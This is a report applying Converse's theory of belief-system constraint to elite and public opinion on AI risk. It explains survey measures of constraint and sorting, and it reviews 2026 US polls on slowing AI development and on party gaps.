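# How ideology organizes views of AI risk among elites and the general public

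## Elites, publics and the idea of a belief system

People have opinions about many risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from lost jobs and online fraud to catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Researchers can study how common each opinion is, and also whether a person's opinions fit together, so that someone who fears losing control of AI also tends to favor regulation, distrust AI companies and vote for a particular party. Political scientists use "ideology" to mean a general outlook, such as left-right, that ties many opinions together in this way. They have long found that ideology is much more common among politically engaged people than among everyone else.

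In the United States, worry about AI crosses party lines. In one poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the center that ran the poll. Yet prominent people in technology, research and government fight over AI in what look like hostile camps. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) offered one explanation for such a gap in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. He argued that the patterns of opinion visible among elites usually fade out a short way below them, and that observers who assume otherwise misread the public.

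### Who the elites are, and what they disagree about

In this report, elites are people with unusual influence over AI or the debate about it. They include technology leaders, who found, run or finance the companies that build AI. AI researchers develop and study the systems, in universities and in those companies. Policy officials are the legislators, regulators and senior staff who write and apply the rules. Some people belong to more than one group. The general public means all adults in a country, as national surveys sample them.

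Two camps dominate the argument over AI risk. Safety advocates want to slow AI development, attach conditions to it or supervise it closely, because of the risk of catastrophe. They typically argue that nobody yet knows how to control systems much more capable than people, and that some mistakes would be irreversible. Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible and see most restraint as the greater harm. They argue that delay means fewer medical cures and less economic growth, and may hand the lead to a rival country.

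A third position treats AI as an ordinary technology whose present harms matter most. Its holders expect AI to spread through society only as fast as institutions and habits change, and they worry more about biased decisions, surveillance or bad working conditions than about extinction. They are hard to place on a single scale from caution to speed because they may want strict regulation, as safety advocates do, but dismiss talk of catastrophe, as accelerationists do.

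The camps also don't match the two parties or the three elite groups. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump, a Republican, has resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. Few Americans think one party handles AI better than the other. Voters therefore get little clear guidance from party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand.

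### What holds a belief system together

Converse thought the word "ideology" had become muddled through its many uses, and he preferred the term "belief system", meaning a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint. Constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. In his example, when constraint is high, an observer who knows that someone opposes expanding Social Security can usually guess correctly that the person is a conservative who also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive income taxes.

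Besides this constraint at a single moment, Converse described a dynamic kind, in which a person who changes one opinion may have to change others to accommodate it. Suppose a loyal party supporter learns that the party has reversed its position on a policy she favors. She can like the party less or change her mind about the policy, and whichever view she keeps is more central to her belief system.

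Converse traced constraint to three sources. The first is logic, which he thought the least important. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a healthier budget balance at once. But a contradiction only troubles people who consider the ideas together, and Americans who favored more welfare services in the 1950s were also, if anything, keener on tax cuts. He cited an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students without pointing out the connections. A week later, the students' answers were more consistent. Just thinking about a subject seems to make people's opinions about it more consistent, and elites think about politics far more often than most people do.

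Psychological constraint comes from a general value or premise that makes separate opinions seem to follow from one another. For social Darwinists, the premise of "survival of the fittest" connected many opinions in this way. The resulting combinations can feel inevitable to the people who hold them but arbitrary to an outsider. In Converse's example, a visitor who knew the Amish would expect the Shakers, another religious community withdrawn from the world, to abhor technical progress, but the Shakers prized it and invented a forerunner of the washing machine.

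His argument relies mostly on the remaining source, social constraint. This arises partly because people in similar jobs or classes share interests and information, but mostly because of how ideas spread. Very few people ever work out a wide-ranging set of ideas that strikes others as a coherent whole. Everyone else receives these ideas in packages and comes to see them as naturally belonging together.

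Much of a belief system is lost as it spreads from elites to the public. Converse separated knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. He supposed that most Americans of his day had picked up the idea that communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. The pairing spreads more easily than the explanation because it is simpler. People with less political information lack even the pairings, and their belief systems are narrower and less constrained. The central objects of these belief systems also change, from abstract principles to visible social groups and leaders, and finally to family, job and immediate associates.

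More recent work supports the emphasis on social sources. Coppock and Green (2022) found that elites' opinions fit together at a given moment but lacked dynamic constraint, meaning that when one opinion changed, the others did not change with it. Their further experiment suggests that elites may be more likely to be criticized for inconsistent positions. If so, a consistent set of opinions may owe as much to a person's social circle as to reasoning from first principles. This may also be true of AI researchers and investors who present their views as a chain of deductions.

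### The evidence from the 1950s

Converse drew on national surveys by the University of Michigan. In 1956 interviewers asked people what they liked and disliked about the parties and presidential candidates, and let them answer in their own words. He sorted the answers into five levels.

| Level | How respondents judged parties and candidates | Share of full sample | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
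| Ideologues | Relied on an abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal-conservative | 2½% | 3½% |
| Near-ideologues | Mentioned a yardstick but used it little, or seemed unsure of its meaning | 9% | 12% |
| Group interest | Considered which groups, such as farmers or workers, a party would help or hurt | 42% | 45% |
| Nature of the times | Credited or blamed parties for peace, war or the economy, or cited one narrow policy | 24% | 22% |
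| No issue content | Mentioned no policy: only party loyalty, personalities or lack of interest | 22½% | 17½% |

Fewer than one person in eight came near to talking about politics ideologically, even under coding that Converse described as lenient. More people recognized the terms "liberal" and "conservative" than used them. When interviewers returned in 1960 and asked about the terms directly, 17% of the sample gave a broad account of the difference, while 37% could not say what the difference meant. Many of the rest thought it was about spending or saving public money.

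People can have well-organized opinions without the vocabulary to describe them, so Converse compared answers to specific questions. In 1958, researchers had interviewed candidates for the US Congress and a national sample about jobs, schools, housing, racial discrimination, foreign aid, military commitments and isolationism. The table gives his average correlations, where 0 means that one opinion does not help to predict another and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.

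| Group | Among domestic issues | Between domestic and foreign issues | Among foreign issues | Between issues and party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional candidates | .53 | .25 | .37 | .39 |
| General public | .23 | .11 | .23 | .11 |

The public's opinions within a single policy area were less connected than the candidates' opinions across two different areas. The gap was especially wide for links to party. Views on federal housing correlated with party preference at .68 among candidates and .18 among the public. Sometimes the direction of a relationship also differed. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools tended to favor an active role abroad, but among the public these two opinions had a weak negative relationship.

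Converse admitted that these averages are a rough summary. Some of the difference could also come from the questions, since the public judged simple statements while candidates answered more elaborate questions about programs. One exception that Converse reported is harder to explain away. The public's answers to two questions directly about Black Americans, one on school desegregation and the other on fair treatment in jobs and housing, correlated at .57, against .31 for a roughly comparable pair among candidates. Ordinary respondents could answer both questions from their feelings about a familiar group, while several candidates got caught up in whether the federal government should fund schools at all. So the public's views can be more constrained than those of elites when the questions concern a visible group.

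### Non-attitudes and issue publics

Low correlations might still conceal personal belief systems that are coherent to each holder but different from everyone else's. If so, each person's answers should at least stay the same over time. But on a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two interviews some two years apart, when coin-flipping would have produced ten. Converse estimated that the figure for members of Congress would be eighteen, but he inferred this from voting records. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, points out that he had no repeat interviews with American elites, so the evidence for elites is much weaker than the evidence for the public.

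Answers from 1956 predicted people's 1960 answers as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that the public contained two kinds of respondent, people with fixed opinions and people who answered more or less at random. He tested this on the most abstract question in the set, whether government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Under his model, everyone who had switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. It was .004. Those who had not switched were a mixture of firm believers and people who had happened to guess the same side twice, so their correlation should be .47, and it was .49.

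A non-attitude is an answer to a survey question from someone with no settled opinion on it. People give such answers to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Smith collected evidence that they are common. In a 1978 survey, 4.7% of people asked to place themselves on a liberal-conservative scale said they did not know; when interviewers explicitly offered "don't know" as an option, 22.4% took it. In a Gallup poll, 96% gave an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, though a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time.

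Converse's model fitted his other issues less well. Smith argues that there is no sharp line between an attitude and a non-attitude, since someone may understand a new question and form a sincere opinion on the spot. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, and attributed much of the variation in answers to imprecise measurement and passing influences. The black-and-white version of the model is probably too strong, but it seems safe to say that many people answer questions they have barely considered.

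In Converse's account, the electorate contains issue publics, often small groups of people who care enough about one issue to have a real opinion on it. None of the eight he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for the housing and power question covered less than a fifth. Membership varied from person to person, so someone who followed racial policy might ignore foreign aid. Among people who belonged to the issue publics for both of two issues, opinions on those issues were connected almost as strongly as they were among candidates. The weak constraint in the full sample came largely from people to whom the questions meant little.

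Converse's figures describe a country with different politics and fewer graduates. *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg, 2019) finds that the ideologically constrained share of the American public has risen sharply since the 1950s. Part of the increase comes from people who never use words like "liberal" but discuss three or more policies when explaining their views of parties and candidates. They know about as much about politics as people who do use the labels. Modern Americans may therefore have more structured views on a new issue than Converse's respondents would have had, so a test on AI has to compare elites and publics of the same period, with his numbers as background.

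### What this implies for AI

AI is new and technical, and the parties have sent mixed signals about it. Converse's theory yields several predictions for such an issue.

People who work on AI or regulate it should have closely related opinions about it. A researcher's view of catastrophic risk, for instance, should predict her views on the pace of development and on licensing. The outlook that connects these opinions need not be left-right; Converse also expected clergy to have more closely related opinions on religious questions than churchgoers. This constraint should also depend on knowledge of the particular subject, so a legislator whose views on taxation are very closely related could have only loosely related views on AI. It would count against the prediction if AI researchers' answers to different questions about AI were nearly unrelated, or no more closely related than the public's.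 Finding most researchers in the middle would be evidence against polarization, meaning opinions gathered at two opposed ends with few people between them, but not against the prediction, because a group can have high constraint without being polarized.

The theory implies that the general public's opinions about AI are only weakly connected to each other and to party or ideology, even if large majorities favor caution. These connections, or constraint, should be stronger among people who pay more attention to AI, and a modest AI issue public should look more like the elites. Strong, orderly connections among people who pay little attention to AI would be a serious problem for the theory. A loud dispute among elites does not mean that the public is following it. During the televised hearings of the McCarthy era, 30% of Americans could not name a single member of Congress who was investigating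 communism.

When interviewed repeatedly, people should often change sides on questions remote from their daily lives, such as who is liable for a model's errors, and less often on whether AI threatens jobs. If inattentive people gave the same answers to the remote questions year after year, it would be wrong to describe those answers as non-attitudes.

This has an important exception, because AI affects things that people know. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern is job losses, including his own, and a Utah science teacher angry that the government lets AI companies do as they like. Two interviews can't represent a country, but one's own job and "these companies" are the sort of concrete object that Converse placed at the center of ordinary belief systems. People's answers to questions that name workers or technology companies should then be more consistent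 with one another than their answers to questions about technical rules. If both sets of answers were equally consistent, this part of the theory would fail for AI.

The last prediction concerns partisan sorting, the degree to which supporters of different parties hold different views on an issue. Converse observed that a new issue often has no obvious place on the left-right scale. Politicians already known as liberal or conservative then find some aspect of it that suits them and drift to one side, their opponents drift to the other, and afterwards the alignment seems logical to everyone. This happened with British entry into the European Common Market, where the parties ended up on the opposite sides from those many had forecast. While politicians' signals on AI remain mixed, sorting should be weak. Once the signals become clear, it should grow, first among attentive partisans. A simple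 enough cue can reach nearly everybody, though, as in 1960, when the news that the Democratic candidate was Catholic spread through almost the whole population. It would contradict this account if inattentive people showed wide party gaps before the parties had taken sides, or if attentive partisans stayed unsorted long after. Converse also allowed that an issue might never join the left-right scale and, if feelings about it became intense enough, might split the existing parties.

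## How researchers measure whether beliefs hang together

Converse's theory is about how opinions go together, which a poll's toplines, the overall percentages of people giving each answer, don't show. In two groups, 70% of people could favor slowing AI development and 70% could favor regulating it, but the groups could still differ in how many people hold both views.

| | Favor both | Favor slowing only | Favor regulating only | Favor neither |
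|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| Group B | 65% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

In group A, 70% of the people who want to slow AI also want to regulate it, but so do 70% of the people who don't want to slow it. Knowing one opinion does not help in guessing the other. In group B the two figures are 93% and 17%. The usual measure for a pair of yes-or-no questions is the phi coefficient:

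φ = (share favoring both − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two toplines, and p₁p₂ is the share that would favor both if the opinions were unrelated, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The denominator is 0.21. Phi is therefore 0 in group A and (0.65 − 0.49) / 0.21, or about 0.76, in group B, so only group B has any constraint even though the toplines are the same.

### Agreement, polarization, sorting and constraint

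Both groups show the same level of agreement. Whether either is polarized depends on how far apart its two sides are, which the table doesn't show. On a seven-point scale, the 70% might all choose 5 and the 30% might all choose 3, each one step from the middle, or they might choose 7 and 1. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.84 in the first case and 7.56 in the second. Answers spread evenly along the scale also have a fairly high variance (4.0), so researchers check for two separate peaks as well.

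Partisan sorting is also distinct from constraint. If Democrats and Republicans in group B each divided exactly as the whole group does, the group would have strong constraint but no sorting. A group could also have clear sorting and almost no constraint. In a hypothetical third group, half Democrats and half Republicans, 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favor each policy. Overall support for each policy is still 70%, and there is a 20-point party gap on both questions. But if the two opinions are unrelated within each party, 50% of the group favors both policies and phi is only 0.05.

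In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) tracked opinions on 47 issues from 1972 to 2004 using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The correlation between an issue and party averaged .17 and rose by .05 per decade, while the correlation between two issues averaged .15 and rose by only .02 per decade. They concluded that the parties had moved apart and voters had re-sorted themselves between them, mostly without acquiring more coherent opinions. In 2004, 40% of respondents were Republicans, but only 6% were Republicans who called themselves conservative and also took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Correlations between issues did grow faster among wealthier people and those interested in politics.

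Not everyone separates these terms. The essay *America’s Polarized Public* (2013), in The American Interest, describes sorting and polarization as two sides of one phenomenon. Baldassarri and Gelman treat constraint as a kind of polarization, for a mathematical reason. If a person's overall position is the average of k opinions, each with variance 1 and correlation r with each of the others, the variance of that position is [1 + (k − 1)r] / k. With four opinions, it rises from 0.25 when r is 0 to 0.625 when r is 0.5. More people end up far from the center, even though the overall results on each question haven't changed. That is a fair point, but separate words seem better because a group can be highly constrained while everyone in it holds mild views.

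Newer work suggests that constraint has since increased. In the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, the sociologist Austin Kozlowski discusses research he did with James Murphy in which people's issue positions increasingly line up with each other and not just with party. Hare (2021), in *Constrained Citizens*, finds that Americans' attitudes fitted a single left-right dimension increasingly well from 1980 to 2016, at every level of political sophistication. Abramowitz (2021), in *Peak Polarization*, reports correlations of .48 to .76 between opinions in six policy areas in 2020. Those figures are much higher than Baldassarri and Gelman's partly because he combined several questions in each area, which reduces random error. He also left out issues such as trade, on which the parties did not clearly differ. AI still looks more like trade than like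 abortion, so his figures are a poor guide to opinion on AI.

### Measures for many opinions at once

The simplest summary is the average correlation. Among k questions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 47 issues make 1,081. For each pair the researcher divides the covariance of the answers by the product of their standard deviations, which gives the correlation r (phi is the same calculation for yes-or-no answers), and then averages:

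average r = (sum of r over all pairs) / [k(k − 1)/2]

Researchers first have to code answers to all the questions in the same direction, or positive and negative correlations will cancel out. This is easy for questions about taxes but may not be for questions about AI. Someone who fears misuse could see support for freely downloadable models as the bold answer, while someone who fears corporate power could see it as the cautious one.

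Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of answers that varies most from person to person. This first component's share of the total variance is λ₁/k, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations between questions and k is the number of questions. If every pair of questions has the same positive correlation r, then λ₁ = 1 + (k − 1)r. The share therefore depends on k as well as r, so a reported share means little without the number of questions. With correlations of 0.2, the first component accounts for 36% of the variance for five questions and 28% for ten. If the questions were completely unrelated, the shares would be 20% and 10%.

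Hare used a relative of this method, item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. In its simplest form, the probability that a person supports a policy is

P(support) = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

where θ is the person's position on the underlying dimension, b is the position at which support and opposition are equally likely, and a is the question's "discrimination". When a is 2, people one unit above and one unit below b support the policy 88% and 12% of the time. When a is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the dimension barely matters. An advantage over a single average is that researchers can see which opinions belong to the dimension and which only happen to be in the same survey.

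To test whether a named ideology organizes opinion, researchers predict each opinion from it and calculate

R² = 1 − (squared errors using ideology) / (squared errors using only the average answer)

An R² of 0 means ideology is useless as a predictor, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared, so a modest correlation gives a very small R². Baldassarri and Gelman describe their average correlation of .17 as party predicting 17% of people's opinions, but a correlation of .17 explains only about 3% of the variance. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* estimates that one ideological dimension accounts for about a seventh of the variation in Americans' answers on prominent issues. Stable preferences particular to each person account for three sevenths, and answers that change from one interview to the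 next account for the other three sevenths. Allowing a second dimension doubles ideology's share.

Belief networks treat each opinion as a point and draw lines between the opinions that predict each other. Many use partial correlations, which remove what two opinions x and y share with a third, z:

r(xy, holding z fixed) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If support for slowing AI and support for regulating it correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.6 with distrust of AI companies, the partial correlation between them, controlling for distrust, is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22. Distrust accounts for most of the original correlation, and would then be a central point in the network. Researchers can compare how dense two groups' networks are and which opinions are most connected. But Mark Brandt, who studies belief systems, told the Niskanen Center in an interview that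 most such networks come from comparing many people at once, whereas he thinks of a belief system as belonging to an individual. In any measure based on a single survey, two opinions may go together across a population without any one person having connected them.

### Latent class analysis

The measures so far describe relations between questions. Latent class analysis instead sorts the people, by their pattern of answers. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden classes, and that within a class the answers to different questions are unrelated. All the correlation in the full sample then comes from mixing the classes together. For yes-or-no questions, the probability of a given pattern of answers is

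P(pattern) = Σ over classes of [class size × product of the chances of each answer in that class]

The analysis goes as follows.

1. The researcher picks the questions and a number of classes, say two.
2. The computer starts with a guess at the size of each class and at how likely its members are to say yes to each question.
3. Using these guesses, it calculates each respondent's probability of belonging to each class.
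4. It re-estimates the class sizes and answer probabilities, counting each respondent toward each class in proportion to those probabilities. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle, usually from several starting points, because a bad start can lead to a poor solution.
5. The researcher repeats everything with one class, three, four and so on, and compares the results on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. A common choice is BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n, where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, m the number of quantities estimated and n the number of respondents. Lower is better.

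As an example of step 3, suppose 60% of people belong to a cautious class whose members each have a 90% chance of supporting each of three restrictions on AI, and 40% belong to a relaxed class whose members have a 30% chance. Someone supports the first two restrictions and opposes the third. The probability of being in the cautious class and giving these answers is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0486, and for the relaxed class it is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0252. The chance that this person belongs to the cautious class is therefore 0.0486 / 0.0738, or about 66%. For numerical scales, latent profile analysis classifies people in the same way, but uses each class's averages and variances instead of its members' chances of saying yes.

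In the opening example, a single class with a 70% chance of each opinion reproduces group A exactly, while group B needs at least two classes. The method will also divide people who vary smoothly from calm to worried into low, medium and high groups, so finding several classes does not show that people belong to distinct camps. Classes are more informative when their profiles cross, for example if one favors strict regulation but dismisses the risk of extinction while another fears extinction but distrusts regulators.

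### When nearly everyone agrees

Large majorities limit how much constraint anyone can observe. If 95% of people favor regulating AI and 60% favor slowing it, the two opinions cannot match perfectly, because at least 35% of people must hold the first without the second. When p₁ is the smaller topline, the highest possible phi is

maximum φ = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))]

which here is only 0.28. For toplines of 64% and 80%, roughly those for "too fast" and for prioritizing human control in the Associated Press coverage described earlier, the ceiling is 0.67. A phi of 0.25 would be near the maximum in the first case and unremarkable in the second.

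Even when two questions have the same overall split of answers, so that phi (the correlation between two yes-or-no answers) can reach 1, lopsided opinion can hide a connection between them. Suppose two opinions always go together, but 3% of answers to each question are recorded wrongly at random. If people divide evenly, phi falls from 1 to 0.88. If 95% are on one side, it falls to 0.59, because mistakes make up a large share of the recorded dissenters. Questions with graded answers help, since people who agree that AI needs rules may still differ over how strict the rules should be. Without such questions, the beliefs of an almost unanimous public will look unconnected even if they are connected, and so will those of a sample of elites drawn entirely from one camp.

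### Vague questions and random error

The main objection to Converse is that much of the inconsistency he found may be measurement error. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that survey questions and their answer categories are vague, so a person with a steady opinion may choose "agree" one year and "disagree" another. He estimated the size of this error, applied the estimate to Converse's data and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions, not the respondents. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same subject so that random errors would partly cancel. They also found that stable opinions were widespread, at least about broad policy areas.

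The standard correction uses reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.5 among elites and 0.2 among the public. If elites' answers to both questions have a reliability of 0.8, their corrected correlation is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the public's answers have a reliability of 0.5, theirs is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the gap narrows from 0.3 to 0.225. But if the public's reliability were 0.3, its corrected correlation would be 0.67, and the public would appear more constrained than the elites. Any comparison that corrects only one group, or borrows a reliability from another survey, is therefore suspect.

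Averaging questions raises reliability in a predictable way:

reliability of k questions = k × rel / [1 + (k − 1) × rel]

Four comparable questions with a reliability of 0.5 each make a scale with a reliability of 0.8. But combining questions doesn't cancel all error, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which creates correlations between questions worded in the same direction. Achen noted that this could not explain his results on civil rights, because giving the liberal answer to both questions meant agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other. In a survey made up entirely of worries about AI, it could explain some of the correlation between answers.

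The correction also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that all randomness in people's answers is a fault of the questions. The public correlation of 0.2 and reliability of 0.5 could mean that everyone has real opinions, correlated at 0.4, and the survey measures them badly. But the figures would be the same if half the public had such opinions, measured perfectly, and the other half guessed. The corrected correlation would still be 0.4, but it would describe only half the public. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered another account, in which people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Averaging several questions would reduce that kind of noise too.

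### Knowing "what goes with what"

If the survey questions are to blame for unstable answers, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. Earlier researchers tested this by comparing people with high and low general political knowledge, and got mixed results. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, thought this was the wrong kind of knowledge to compare. They used American and British surveys that interviewed the same people at least twice and asked them to place both themselves and the parties or candidates on each issue. People counted as knowing what goes with what if they put the two sides in the right order in both interviews.

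On scales of four economic questions, the average correlation between a person's earlier and later positions was .34 among people who placed the parties correctly on none of the four issues and .82 among people who placed them correctly on all four. The correlation rose less with general knowledge, from .47 in the bottom fifth to .73 in the top fifth. Adding questions to the scale hardly raised the correlation among people who could not place the parties, which is difficult to explain if bad questions were hiding their steady opinions. The same person also tended to have more stable opinions on issues where she knew the parties' positions than on issues where she did not.

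On most issues, even people who knew where the parties stood had unstable views if they disagreed with their own side. The exceptions included abortion, marijuana and school busing. On abortion and busing, even people who could not place the parties had moderately stable views. Based on both conditions, knowing where the parties stand and agreeing with one's own side, Freeder and colleagues estimated that only 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

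This is strong evidence against the idea that measurement error explains most of the instability, but less direct evidence about constraint. Coppock and Green cite the 20 to 40% as the share of Americans whose opinions are constrained at a single moment, but the study measured whether opinions lasted, and a person can hold lasting opinions in a combination that no party offers. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated interviews in Britain, argues that such people are common and that their unusual combinations of views affect how they vote. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (Freeze and Montgomery 2015) goes further and calls the picture of an unstable, incoherent public overstated and outdated. On present evidence, it seems reasonable to correct for measurement error and expect the gap between elites and the public to shrink, but not to assume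 that everyone has a stable underlying opinion.

The test used by Freeder and colleagues is hard to repeat for AI because it requires parties with clear and different positions. Researchers could instead ask people where safety advocates and accelerationists stand. Many respondents would never have heard of either group, which would be a useful finding.

### Difficulties particular to AI

Few elites answer surveys, and this can inflate measures of constraint, because the people most absorbed in a debate are likely to have both the most connected opinions and the most reason to reply. Suppose a third of AI researchers follow arguments about risk closely, and the correlation between two opinions is 0.6 among them and 0.1 among the rest. If both groups have the same average opinions and the same spread, the correlation for all researchers is about 0.27. If 30% of the close followers and 5% of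 the others answer a survey, the overall response rate is 13%, three quarters of the replies come from close followers, and the correlation in the survey is about 0.48. Weighting the sample by country or job title would not correct this unless those happened to be correlated with interest in the subject.

Correlations are less precise in small samples. With 50 legislators, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.61. With 1,000 members of the public, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.45.

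Experts and the public also tend to get different questions. An expert might have to estimate the probability of human extinction by a certain year, while a member of the public says whether she is "very" or "somewhat" worried. Achen made the same complaint about Converse's comparison of the public with congressional candidates. Even identical wording may not be enough, since one person may take "AI" to mean a chatbot and another a system far more capable than any human. The comparison is fairest when researchers ask both groups the same questions, estimate reliability separately for each group and use the same set of topics throughout.

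Finally, opinions about AI may hang together because of something other than left-right ideology. If opinions in group B split the same way within each party, party would have an R² of zero for each opinion, but phi would still be 0.76. Researchers who looked only for partisan or left-right differences would wrongly conclude that the opinions had no structure. They can avoid this mistake by also measuring trust in companies, optimism about technology and expectations of how fast AI will advance, and checking which of these predict people's other opinions about AI.

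There may also be more than one such outlook. For example, a survey might ask three questions about present harms such as surveillance and three about catastrophe, and find correlations of 0.6 within each set and 0 between them. Opinions would then form two tight groups, and a person's position on one would not predict their position on the other. A principal component analysis would show two components, each explaining 37% of the variance. The average correlation alone could wrongly suggest that the opinions are all loosely connected, since it would be only 0.24 because 9 of the 15 pairs are unrelated.

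## National polls on caution and party differences

Most evidence about American opinion on AI comes from polls that publish one percentage for each question, often with a breakdown by party. These figures can show agreement and partisan sorting, but even very large majorities are not evidence of constraint.

In an Associated Press poll that is among the best recent ones, 64% of adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The AP-NORC Center ran the poll on September 24–28, 2026, interviewing 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a majority of both parties despite a 22-point gap. If the two parties are equally large, that gap amounts to a correlation of about .23 between party and opinion, and party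 explains about 5% of the variance. For comparison, Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of .17 between party and issues for 1972 to 2004.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. But Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries like China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

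A Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, also from September 2026, asked about catastrophe directly. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that people split over whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives some of the results by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% thought it likely that AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out were evenly divided between the two groups. The gap between the groups was a few points wider on what to do about the risk. Pausing development was the choice of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, while 28% and 40%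 wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

### Questions that name a cost

Opponents of regulation most often raise competition with China, and that issue does divide the parties. Comparisons are clearest within a single poll, where the sample and method are the same. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 83% of Democratic and 77% of Republican voters would put protecting the public interest first. But 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone.

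Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) shows a similar division. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The age gap was wider than the party gap, with 56% of people over 64 giving that answer, compared with 26% of those under 30.

However, a Republican can rate both human control and American leadership as very important without saying which should come first. A Politico poll from spring 2026 included that choice, and *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports a division among Trump voters. Among those who did not identify with his MAGA movement, 54% preferred safe and well-regulated AI even if China developed it faster. Those who did identify with it were evenly divided between safety and speed,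 at 42% each.

Some trade-offs hardly reduce support for caution. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter regulation in April even when the question said America might lose its lead as a result. In September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most people seem willing to accept delay in the abstract. Losing to China is different, perhaps because Trump has made it his main argument against slowing down and so given Republicans a party cue. But the cue is not purely Republican, since Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden also stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries.

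Some general questions also show a party gap. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, the parties differed by 19 points on regulation, even though the question did not mention a foreign rival. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 gives the party figures in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The small gaps are mostly on specific safeguards, such as those in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters summarized in Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026).

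| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 | Cawley |
| Guarantee an off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 | Cawley |
| Put the public interest first | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News |
| Regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | 商傳媒 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Limit the building of data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 | 商傳媒 |
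| US leadership in AI is highly important | 34% | 54% | 20, Republicans higher | Pew Research Center |

Comparable evidence from other countries is limited. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Americans were less sure in Pew's survey, where 36% said China was more advanced, 12% said the United States was and a third did not know. People abroad may therefore understand the "falling behind" argument differently, since many don't think their own side is leading. But Public First's results concern capability and trust, so they can't show whether supporters of different parties in other countries share a preference for caution.

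### Whether the parties are moving apart

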